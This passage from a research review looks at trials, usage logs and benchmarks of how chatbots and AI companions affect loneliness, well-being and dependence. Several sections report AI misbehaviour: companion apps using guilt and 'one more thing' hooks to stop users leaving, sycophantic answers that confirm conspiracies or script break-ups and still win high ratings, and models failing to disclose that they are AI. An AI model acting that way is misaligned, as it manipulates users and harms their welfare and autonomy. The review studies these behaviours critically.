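The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging. But the groups had only 78 and 77 people, so a difference had to be at least about 0.45 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.10 standard deviations found for giving up ChatGPT.

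One difference did appear on days 7 and 14, when the Replika group had a stronger desire to connect socially (about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The researchers interpret this desire as a wish to connect with other people, which would be a good sign. But they asked whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and people who felt more in need of comfort would also say yes.

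People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 on day 21. But how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their social health scores. Users who say a chatbot has improved their relationships may partly be expressing how they feel about the chatbot.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game group were still playing, while 22% of the Replika group were still chatting. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that Replika is no more habit-forming than word games. That seems right for people who tried Replika because a study paid them to, but people who seek out a companion may respond differently. Wordle is also a demanding comparison, since many people play it every day without being paid.

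In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, 89 people had social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for ten minutes a day, and 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

Results are more favourable to chatbots when measured straight after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 minutes of talking to an AI companion with the same time spent talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and measured loneliness with three questions. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube, journaling or a task-based AI assistant did, and about as much as a human stranger.

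This result is notable because earlier reviews found no reliable effect on loneliness from other technologies or robot pets. It is also better evidence than interviews with existing users, who may be the people these apps suit.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a similar benefit for mood. Some participants wrote about emotional topics for about a minute each. Others spent the same total time, but a chatbot replied to what they wrote and they answered it. The chatbot group felt better afterwards than the writing group, so the benefit came from more than putting feelings into words.

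### A stranger, a chatbot or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested whether such relief adds up. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes their trial of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, texted daily with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

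404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell over two weeks by about 9% among students who texted another student. It fell by about 2% in each of the other groups, including students who chatted with a chatbot named Sam and students who wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Chatting with Sam did leave students feeling less negative that day than journaling did.

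Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. Scoring the transcripts for empathy would therefore have favored Sam, even though the human partners reduced loneliness more. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students did express much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other.

There are simpler explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a third of the students in these pairs exchanged contact details at the end. Because a fellow student can become a friend or invite you to a party, the trial tested the effect of being introduced to a classmate as well as the difference between human and artificial text messages. It is also unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. If it could not, it was at a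 disadvantage compared with commercial companions.

Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement, but that can't fully explain the result because texting a classmate still helped. Dunn notes, however, that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot could be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

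### How both results can be true

The questionnaires explain part of this. Both the Replika trial and the student trial used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which contains statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" and "I have nobody to talk to". A pleasant chat can make someone feel better for an evening without changing whether they are close to anyone.

The rest is a matter of how quickly relief fades. Suppose each daily chat lowers loneliness by *a* points, and a fraction *r* of whatever relief a person has is left a day later. After many days, the relief remaining just before the next chat settles at

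a(r + r² + r³ + …) = a × r / (1 − r).

Suppose each daily chat provides 10 points of relief. If half of that relief remains the next day, the lasting reduction builds up to 10 points. If only 5% remains, the lasting reduction is about 0.5 points, which a trial with 100 people per group would be very unlikely to detect.

A hedonist would count that relief as a gain in welfare, even if none of it showed up in a survey on day 15. To detect it, researchers need to ask people how they feel at random times of day during the trial as well as at the end.

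### Advice that people followed

Advice might do more lasting good than comfort, because people can act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to it about their hobbies. About 95% returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

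| Outcome | Personal advice | Hobby chat | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% | +16 percentage points (10 to 22) |
| Well-being straight afterwards | | | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Well-being at follow-up | | | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |

The well-being score combines ten questionnaires on matters such as depression, anxiety, mood and job satisfaction. (The control group had advice to follow because GPT-4o offers suggestions even in conversations about hobbies.)

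The paper's abstract reports that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", while its discussion section reports that conversations temporarily boosted it. Both can be true because people felt better after their conversation than before it, but those who had discussed a problem improved less than those who had talked about gardening or football.

The advice may have helped even though the trial found no lasting difference between the groups. People who followed it improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than people who didn't. Only 16 percentage points more people followed advice in the main group than in the control group. Even if following the advice caused the whole 0.11 difference, we would expect the main group's average to be only 0.16 × 0.11 = 0.02 higher. The trial can't rule out an effect that small.

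There is also reason to doubt that following the advice caused the improvement. People who followed advice about their hobbies improved at least as much as those who followed advice about serious problems. Those who followed advice of either kind may have been more motivated to change their lives than those who didn't, or more inclined to report both good behaviour and good results.

People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice, which would be dangerous if the advice were bad, but in this trial it rarely was. A filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, and these made up only 0.09% of the total. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group were noticeably more depressed or anxious by the follow-up, with no clear difference between groups. Since everyone talked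 to GPT-4o, the trial can't show how many would have deteriorated without those conversations.

Luettgau and colleagues also varied the model, so one of their results is directly relevant to the gap. Giving GPT-4o access to people's personal details slightly increased both the share who followed its advice (77.7%, compared with 73.6% without access) and users' well-being at follow-up, by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08).

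### What the chatbot replaces

The student trial, like the UPDATE trial of diets, shows that a result depends heavily on what the treatment is compared with. Sam and a diary did not differ in their effect on loneliness, but a classmate reduced it by 9%, more than twice as much as Sam did.

The right comparator depends on the decision. A university choosing between a chatbot subscription and a scheme that pairs up new students should use the comparison with a classmate, which favours pairing. For someone who can't sleep at three in the morning, YouTube or doing nothing is a more realistic alternative, and the 15-minute experiment suggests that a companion chatbot would help for a while. Neither comparison shows which of two versions of its chatbot a company should release.

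### Chatbots built to improve well-being

An app designed to improve well-being may be a better test of what AI can do for people than a general-purpose chatbot or a companion. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, has short conversations with users and then recommends exercises based on well-being research. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use the app or join a waiting list. The students who used it reported better well-being on several measures, including loneliness.

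This result is more positive than Sam's, perhaps because Sam offered comfort during the conversation, while Sunnie gives people something to do afterward. But comparing the app with a waiting list makes a positive result easier to get, because people on the list know they are getting nothing, while people using a well-being app may expect to feel better and report that they do. The exercises may also have produced most of the benefit, in which case a booklet might have helped as much. A trial of the app with and without Sunnie would show what the chatbot adds.

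*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, through their first four weeks. The researchers regard their findings as preliminary support for such products. Three of the four have positions at Slingshot AI. The study had no comparison group, which makes it hard to attribute any improvement to Ash, because people often turn to a mental health app when they feel especially bad and would have recovered somewhat anyway. The study did look for inflated self-perception, a harm that a sycophantic chatbot might cause and that earlier evaluations rarely checked for.

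Other researchers have tested specialised chatbots as treatments for depression and anxiety, but Luettgau and colleagues see no consensus yet on the treatments' long-term effectiveness. Existing results justify some optimism about chatbots designed to improve a welfare outcome, but they don't show that ordinary chatbots have the same benefits.

### Which measurements the studies used

Continued use was a poor guide to welfare in these trials. In the student trial, more people kept up the routine with Sam than with the journal, though the two had done equally little for loneliness. In the Replika trial, far more people kept playing word games than kept using Replika, but there was no detectable difference in loneliness between the groups. The table lists the measures behind the results above. A blank cell means none of those results depends on that kind of measure.

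| Study | Comparator | Approval | Engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Other voices and topics | Trust in and attraction to the chatbot | Voluntary use over four weeks | Loneliness and contact with people |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Whether users thought it helped their relationships | Use four weeks after the trial | Loneliness and social health over three weeks |
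| De Freitas and colleagues | A person, YouTube or nothing | | | Loneliness straight afterwards |
| *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* | Journaling | | | Mood straight afterwards |
| Student trial (UBC) | A fellow student or a journal | | Use after the trial | Daily mood, and loneliness after two weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chat about hobbies | | | Well-being, depression and anxiety after two to three weeks |
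| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Waiting list | | | Well-being and loneliness over six weeks |
| Van Swearingen and colleagues | None | | Use over four weeks | Psychological functioning over four weeks |

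## What usage logs and surveys show about heavy use and dependence

Most people in these trials talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day because researchers paid them to. Someone who seeks out a companion chatbot and talks to it for hours a day may respond quite differently. Researchers can hardly assign people to do that for a year, so they study such users through company logs, surveys and donated transcripts. These sources show who uses chatbots heavily and how those people are doing, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the chatbot is the cause.

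### A few people account for most emotional use

OpenAI and MIT examined more than three million ChatGPT conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. To protect privacy, they had a language model read the conversations and answer set questions, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who were among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

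Power users had more emotional conversations than other users by every measure, and more than twice as many by some. But of the roughly 6,000 power users analysed in detail, most almost never showed any given sign of emotional use. Only the top tenth for each sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use is therefore a poor guide to emotional use, and an average over all heavy users would hide the people of most concern.

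The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users, 1,743 of them power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but few people in either group did. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed some of the heaviest voice users. Its questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT rather than how their lives were going.

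For most power users, the share of their conversations that was emotional stayed level or fell over the following weeks, but it rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the model or something in these users' lives had caused the rise.

In the four-week ChatGPT trial at MIT, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most were most often in the condition with the engaging voice and no assigned topic. The researchers assigned the voices at random, so the voice may have contributed to their heavy use. This evidence is tentative because the group included only about 98 people, spread over nine conditions.

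### Who turns to a chatbot for company?

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the Character.AI survey that inspired the "social snack" comparison. The survey covered 1,131 American adults who used the app, 237 of whom donated chats containing 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Asking only for people's main reason therefore misses a lot of companionship use.

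People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being, apparently on a 1-to-7 scale, than people who used them just as intensively for other reasons (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). Well-being was also lower when the researchers identified companionship use from users' descriptions or transcripts. Yet in the survey data, more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being.

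The paper reports that companionship had a stronger link to low well-being among intensive users. Its coefficients suggest that the gap between companionship users and others grew with intensity because the other heavy users were doing better than light ones, while heavy companionship users were doing about as well as light ones. Among people with other main reasons for use, each standard deviation of extra intensity went with well-being 0.30 higher. For companionship users, the model adds −0.31 to that figure, which gives −0.01.

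Self-disclosure is more worrying, because by the same calculation, each additional standard deviation of disclosure was associated with well-being 0.30 lower among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). But neither pattern was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from users' descriptions instead of their stated main reason.

Reverse causation could explain all of this, with low well-being leading people to chatbots. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot and to confide in it. Some of the problems they confided, such as distress from childhood trauma, clearly began long before they downloaded the app.

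The survey is also subject to selection bias because it covered only current users. Leaving out people who had quit would make companions look better than they are if most of those people had found them useless, but worse if most had left because a companion had helped them through a difficult time.

### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help to separate cause from effect. In its simplest form, the analysis estimates two equations:

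later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use,

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness.

If chatbots make people lonelier, b should be positive, and if lonely people turn to chatbots, d should be positive; both can be true at once.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use in more than 2,000 adults. They surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader and more stable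 measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

Heavy chatbot use can also come before loneliness without causing it. As in the invented example about the MIT trial, a break-up between two surveys can cause both heavy chatbot use and lasting loneliness, some of which comes after the use.

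Noise in questionnaire scores can also make chatbots appear to affect loneliness when they don't. Suppose each person's loneliness stays constant and has a correlation of 0.3 with chatbot use. If 70% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects real differences in loneliness and the rest is noise, adjusting for the first score removes only part of the difference between light and heavy users. Chatbot use would still predict the second score, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.08.

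Scores also tend to drift back towards the average. In the MIT trial, people who began with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), and people who used it more tended to lose contact over the month (r = −0.22). Yet those who began with the least contact tended to gain a little (r = −0.07). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* suggests regression to the mean as an explanation. Someone who joins a study when they have unusually little social contact will probably report more a month later, whatever they do in between.

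Quasi-experiments compare people who start using a product with similar people who don't, without assigning anyone at random. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined this approach with users' own accounts. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says the effects depend heavily on context and warns users not to assume that what feels good now will help them later. The comparison is reliable only if the groups are well matched, and people may start using a companion because of a crisis that the researchers can't see.

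### A year on Character.AI

In September 2026, much of the same team published *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on Character.AI users. They surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They tested the displacement hypothesis, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people and so lowers well-being.

Their results fit this hypothesis, but the effects they estimate are very small. At the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more time in person went with well-being about 0.14 higher. Multiplying these gives the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through human contact:

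−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024 standard deviations.

By the paper's own estimates, less time in person explained about 29% (0.024 / 0.084) of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, although the abstract states that it "mainly" explained the link. After the researchers accounted for time in person, a link of −0.06 remained. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it was zero.

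The researchers asked about time spent with others in person only at the second survey, when they also measured the chatbot use and well-being that it was supposed to link. The data would look the same if people who felt low saw their friends less and passed the time with a chatbot instead. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks is better evidence that chatbot use displaces time with others, because participants saw others more during the break, but few of them had been using ChatGPT for company.

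Intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the one-off survey, but with lower well-being in the follow-up, after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being. Part of the reason may be that the intensity scale includes pride in telling others about one's chatbot use as well as hours of use. People who feel good about their lives may be more willing to say they are proud of things. If so, a one-off survey can show an effect in the wrong direction.

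Dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 at the first survey and 4.41 at the second, but the first figure includes all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, and people with lower well-being were more likely to return. The researchers adjusted their main analyses for each person's estimated chance of returning, but they could not adjust for reasons for returning that they hadn't measured.

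### Did people who liked Replika fare better?

Unlike these studies, *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, compares how much people like a chatbot with how they fare. It uses 36,027 messages from 52 Replika users in the trial that compared Replika with word games. The author coded the transcripts for 16 features of Replika's messages and 28 of the users' messages, and compared these features with what the users had reported about their preferences and well-being.

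Users' preferences did not correlate with their well-being. Preference was associated with treating Replika as closer, praising it, expressing distress and dwelling on negative thoughts. Worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness were associated with largely different signs of distress. If further research confirms this, a company that studied its most satisfied users would learn little about which users' well-being was declining.

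A sample of 52 people is too small to establish that the two are unrelated. Even an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.27 to 0.27, and a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least 0.38. The large number of messages helps to describe each person's conversations, but it doesn't increase the number of people whose well-being could have changed.

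The individual signs of distress are even less certain. With 44 features and four outcomes, 176 correlations are possible, and about nine would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The thesis also compares people who used the same product. Even if satisfied users fare no better than dissatisfied ones, the better-liked of two versions of Replika could still be better for users.

### Ratings of disempowering conversations

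In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used far more data but a less direct measure of welfare. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or leads them to act against their values.

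A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each conversation's potential to cause it, from none to severe. They then applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What Claude may distort | Example | Severe potential | Ratings when potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when the user seemed to have been affected |
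|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Confirms that the user is the target of a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Declares the user's partner "toxic" | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Scripts a break-up message, which the user sends | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Conversations with disempowering potential got better ratings than average. This was true in every subject area, so the difference isn't just due to people rating conversations about their personal lives more highly. Training directly on these ratings could make such conversations more common.

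The last column seems to show users changing their minds after they suffered the consequences. The method partly explains this, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. Someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for beliefs doesn't have this problem and is more troubling. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them were still happy with the conversation. Asking them for feedback later would not help unless they had found out they were wrong.

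The user ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering one. Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and probably over-report both very good and very bad conversations. The check on the automatic ratings was lenient. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level unless the human's rating was "severe".

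Potential for disempowerment doesn't necessarily mean lower welfare either. Patients often benefit from deferring to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. The strongest evidence of harm comes from the few cases in which users regretted an action, such as sending a message in words that didn't feel like their own.

The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. A reward model trained on more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore not favour such answers as users do, but this one did little to reduce them.

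### Is heavy use dependence?

Hours of use show that people keep returning to a chatbot, but not whether they find it hard to give up or still find it worthwhile. Someone who spends three hours every evening writing stories with Character.AI may enjoy it without being dependent on it.

The Claude study found conversations that look much more like dependence. Some users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first. They also worried about running out of messages. The sign most like addiction was that they came back after saying they would manage on their own. Anthropic found severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. The share of users who are severely reliant could be lower, because a dependent person has many conversations, or higher, because many dependent people may never mention their reliance.

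The Character.AI surveys suggest that most users are attached to the chatbots but able to stop using them. At the first survey, users tended to agree that they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared (4.97 out of 7), but not that they felt out of touch after a while without them (3.54). By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using the app. People who had used it mainly for companionship were about as likely to continue as others who had used it as intensively. This is evidence against the idea that companionship itself makes an app hard to leave, but the surveys don't show how many of the remaining 331 had tried to quit and failed.

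Some people react strongly when a company changes or withdraws their chatbot. Replika users have described feeling betrayed or abandoned after updates, much as if a partner or close friend had changed. ChatGPT users complained when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and the company then temporarily restored it (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). In the OpenAI survey, power users reported slightly more distress than others at changes to the model's voice or personality.

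The grief people feel when a company takes away a chatbot shows that it mattered to them, and the grief is itself a loss of welfare. But it would be just as natural if the chatbot had been good for them. It is also a reaction to having the chatbot taken away, whereas dependence concerns what happens when people want to stop using it.

"Problematic use", a narrower term from Impram and Szabo's review of 12 studies, fits this evidence better than "attachment" or "addiction", neither of which the review found established. Some Claude users seem to have lost control of a habit, but the evidence that Character.AI use crowds out the rest of users' lives is weak. The review doesn't rule out addiction, and in the four-week UK trial some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, but the trial didn't test whether they could stop.

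A better test would start with heavy users who say they want to cut down, and record whether they succeed. Researchers could then block access for a month for a randomly chosen half of those who fail. If those who were blocked ended up better off than the other half and were glad of the block, that would be good evidence that they had been dependent. If they ended up worse off and wanted the chatbot back for good reason, their heavy use had probably been doing them some good.

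## Automated tests and other stand-ins for welfare

A developer can't follow users for months to learn whether each update has helped them, so it needs a proxy, a measure that is practical to collect before a release and still predicts how users will fare. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test drugs meant to prolong life, and they have worked out conditions under which an early measure can substitute for a later one.

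### What makes a proxy valid

Doctors call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. An example is the time before a cancer starts growing again, used in place of survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for judging surrogates, which *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) sets out formally. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

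P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy).

For a chat model, the treatment is the version a user gets, the proxy might be a rating, and the outcome might be loneliness a month later. If the rating is a valid proxy, users who gave the same rating should be equally lonely whichever version they got. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) describes how researchers test this. They confirm that the treatment is related to the proxy, then check whether the treatment's effect on the outcome falls to zero after adjusting for the proxy.

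Immediate ratings failed this test in the shopping experiment. Before customers learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, even though one had served them far better.

Checking only that users who give high ratings also fare well does not show that raising ratings will improve welfare. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that a treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when the two are perfectly correlated.

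In an invented example, the happier half of a chatbot's users press thumbs-up after 60% of conversations and score 70 on a welfare scale, while the unhappier half press it after 40% and score 50. An update then makes the model more flattering, which raises everyone's thumbs-up rate by 3 percentage points and lowers everyone's welfare by 3 points. The happier users still press thumbs-up more often and still have higher welfare, so the correlation across users is as strong as before. That correlation comes from differences between users and doesn't show how the update affected them.

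Researchers therefore distinguish an association across patients from one across trials. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026), a review of blood cancer trials, explains that researchers estimate the second by testing, across many trials, whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Without this test, regulators can approve a drug for improving a surrogate that doesn't predict the outcome. The US drug regulator gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, then revoked the approval in 2011 after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer.

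### Four updates to a model

For chat models, the equivalent of many trials is many updates. Suppose a company tests four updates on randomly chosen users and measures their welfare, which companies rarely do. Two weeks later, it also asks them whether they regret anything they did because of the chatbot. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Update | Change in thumbs-up rate (percentage points) | Change in welfare (points) | Change in regret rate (percentage points) |
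|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | +3 | −3 | +4 |

A company that relied on thumbs-up ratings would release all four updates. If their effects are additive, its approval rate would rise by 10 points and its users' welfare would fall by 2 points. Updates 1 and 4 raised approval equally, even though one improved welfare the most and the other reduced it the most. The correlation between the changes in approval and welfare is exactly zero.

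Changes in regret have a correlation of −0.98 with changes in welfare. The best-fitting line is

predicted change in welfare = 0.33 − 0.83 × change in regret rate.

If the company released only updates that reduced regret, it would release update 1 and reject the rest. But regret is an imperfect guide, because it rose by the same amount after updates 2 and 3 even though only one of them lowered welfare.

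Four updates are also too few to trust the line much. Medical researchers calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the surrogate from which they can predict a real change in the outcome. Here, regret would have to fall by about 3.6 percentage points before the company could predict with 95% confidence that an update had raised welfare, and even update 1 lowered it by less than that. With twenty updates scattered around the line in the same way, a fall of about 0.9 points would be enough.

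The company should also avoid training the model to reduce reported regret. The model could learn to keep people from noticing their mistakes, and the line fitted to past updates would then no longer apply to new ones.

### Asking users later

The simplest delayed measures are a second rating and a question about regret, both collected days or weeks after the conversation. The shopping experiment and the Claude ratings suggest that these help only if people know by then how things turned out.

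Regret depends partly on luck. Someone may regret leaving a job on sensible advice because a recession followed, or not regret sending a reckless message because the reply was kind. Random assignment reduces this problem by giving both versions of a model about the same mix of lucky and unlucky users. A more serious problem is that one version may itself suppress regret. The sycophantic model in the *Science* experiments made people feel more in the right about their conflicts, which leaves them less to regret. Asking about regret could therefore miss some of the harm sycophancy does.

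Companies could also ask people how much of their recent use they wish they had avoided. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the conflict between immediate and considered desires with a person who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. If welfare is the satisfaction of considered desires, unwanted use measures its loss almost directly. Unwanted use seems less closely linked to mood. When researchers paid people to cut their social media use by almost an hour a day, their happiness and anxiety did not change significantly.

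Some evidence supports using time with other people as a proxy for welfare. People who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks saw others more and became slightly less lonely. But in the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, people with the sycophantic model became less satisfied with their social lives even though they did not spend detectably less time with others.

These two results also involve different comparisons. Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Developers need to compare versions of a model, and a measure that detects the difference between using AI and not using it may still be too crude for that.

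### What happens at goodbye

Session length alone is a weak measure of value, and what happens after a user tries to leave is more informative. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people judged whether the companion's last reply was manipulative. Manipulative replies included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, and pretending to hold them back by the arm.

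The rate of clinging farewells was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth, the well-being app Flourish, had none. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though its developer had experimented with selecting replies for engagement, so optimising for engagement does not always produce clinging farewells.

The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Others read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." They stayed for 98 seconds, only 82 seconds longer, and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is large mainly because people who got a polite farewell hardly wrote anything.

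Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the same hook with a neutral farewell. The hook made people more curious (68 versus 52 on a 100-point scale after a long chat) but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing (57 versus 58). This design change raised engagement without making the product more appealing.

Complaints and cancellations would not reveal the manipulation in a "one more thing" reply. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange ending in either a neutral reply or one of these replies meant to keep the user from leaving. Begging the user to stay raised people's intention to quit the app to 70 points, from 46 with the neutral reply. With the "one more thing" reply, intention to quit was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply, although people recognised the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative.

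A developer could easily track how long users stay after saying goodbye. This would miss most conversations, since people said goodbye in only 12–23% of those the researchers examined, though more often in long ones. A bigger limitation is that the experiments did not track people's welfare. Staying another 80 seconds is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the measure is useful mainly if companions that try to keep users from leaving also do more harmful things at other times.

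### Classifiers run on logs

An automated classifier can label every conversation for signs of distress, dependence or flattery and is much cheaper than a survey, but it can miss a great deal. *Confiding in AI* applied OpenAI's Model Spec Eval, an automated check against the company's rules for model behaviour, to 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis. The check reliably flagged replies that broke the rules on crises, but it was inconsistent about milder distress and almost never flagged sycophancy.

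A more sensitive classifier would still need validating. The thesis linked some signs of distress to declining well-being across users but, as with thumbs-up ratings, this correlation doesn't show that users will be better off after an update that makes these signs rarer.

### Benchmarks of model behaviour

Benchmarks cost even less to run because they don't need users. Researchers send a model a fixed set of messages, and another model judges the answers. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first wrote a design code with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Under the code, chatbots should not claim to have a human life, express feelings, flatter users, offer themselves as a replacement for human relationships, or prolong conversations beyond what the user wants.

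They searched 3.2 million real messages to ChatGPT for ones that provoke such behaviour, and had language models rewrite other messages to provoke it more often. This gave them 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks, each testing whether an answer breaks one of nine rules. The benchmark covered 22 models when it came out in May 2026, and the latest version covers 26.

| Model | Share of checks violated |
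|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% |

These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only checks that at least one older model had failed. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, and it largely held up on 229 longer conversations that the researchers have kept private so that developers can't train on them. Grok 4.7 again did best there, though it failed 20.1% of the checks.

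A model's total score can improve even as one of its behaviours gets worse. Claude Opus 5.5 imitated human speech less than its predecessor, but its rate of failing to disclose that it is an AI rose by 16 points. Whether users are better off depends on how much harm each behaviour does, but the total gives every check the same weight. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as demonstrated harm.

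In the UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, the warm models simulated emotions and claimed lived experience. Both violate this code, so the warm models would presumably have scored much worse on the benchmark than the cold ones. Warmth increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so the benchmark might predict attachment better than health, at least over a few hours of use.

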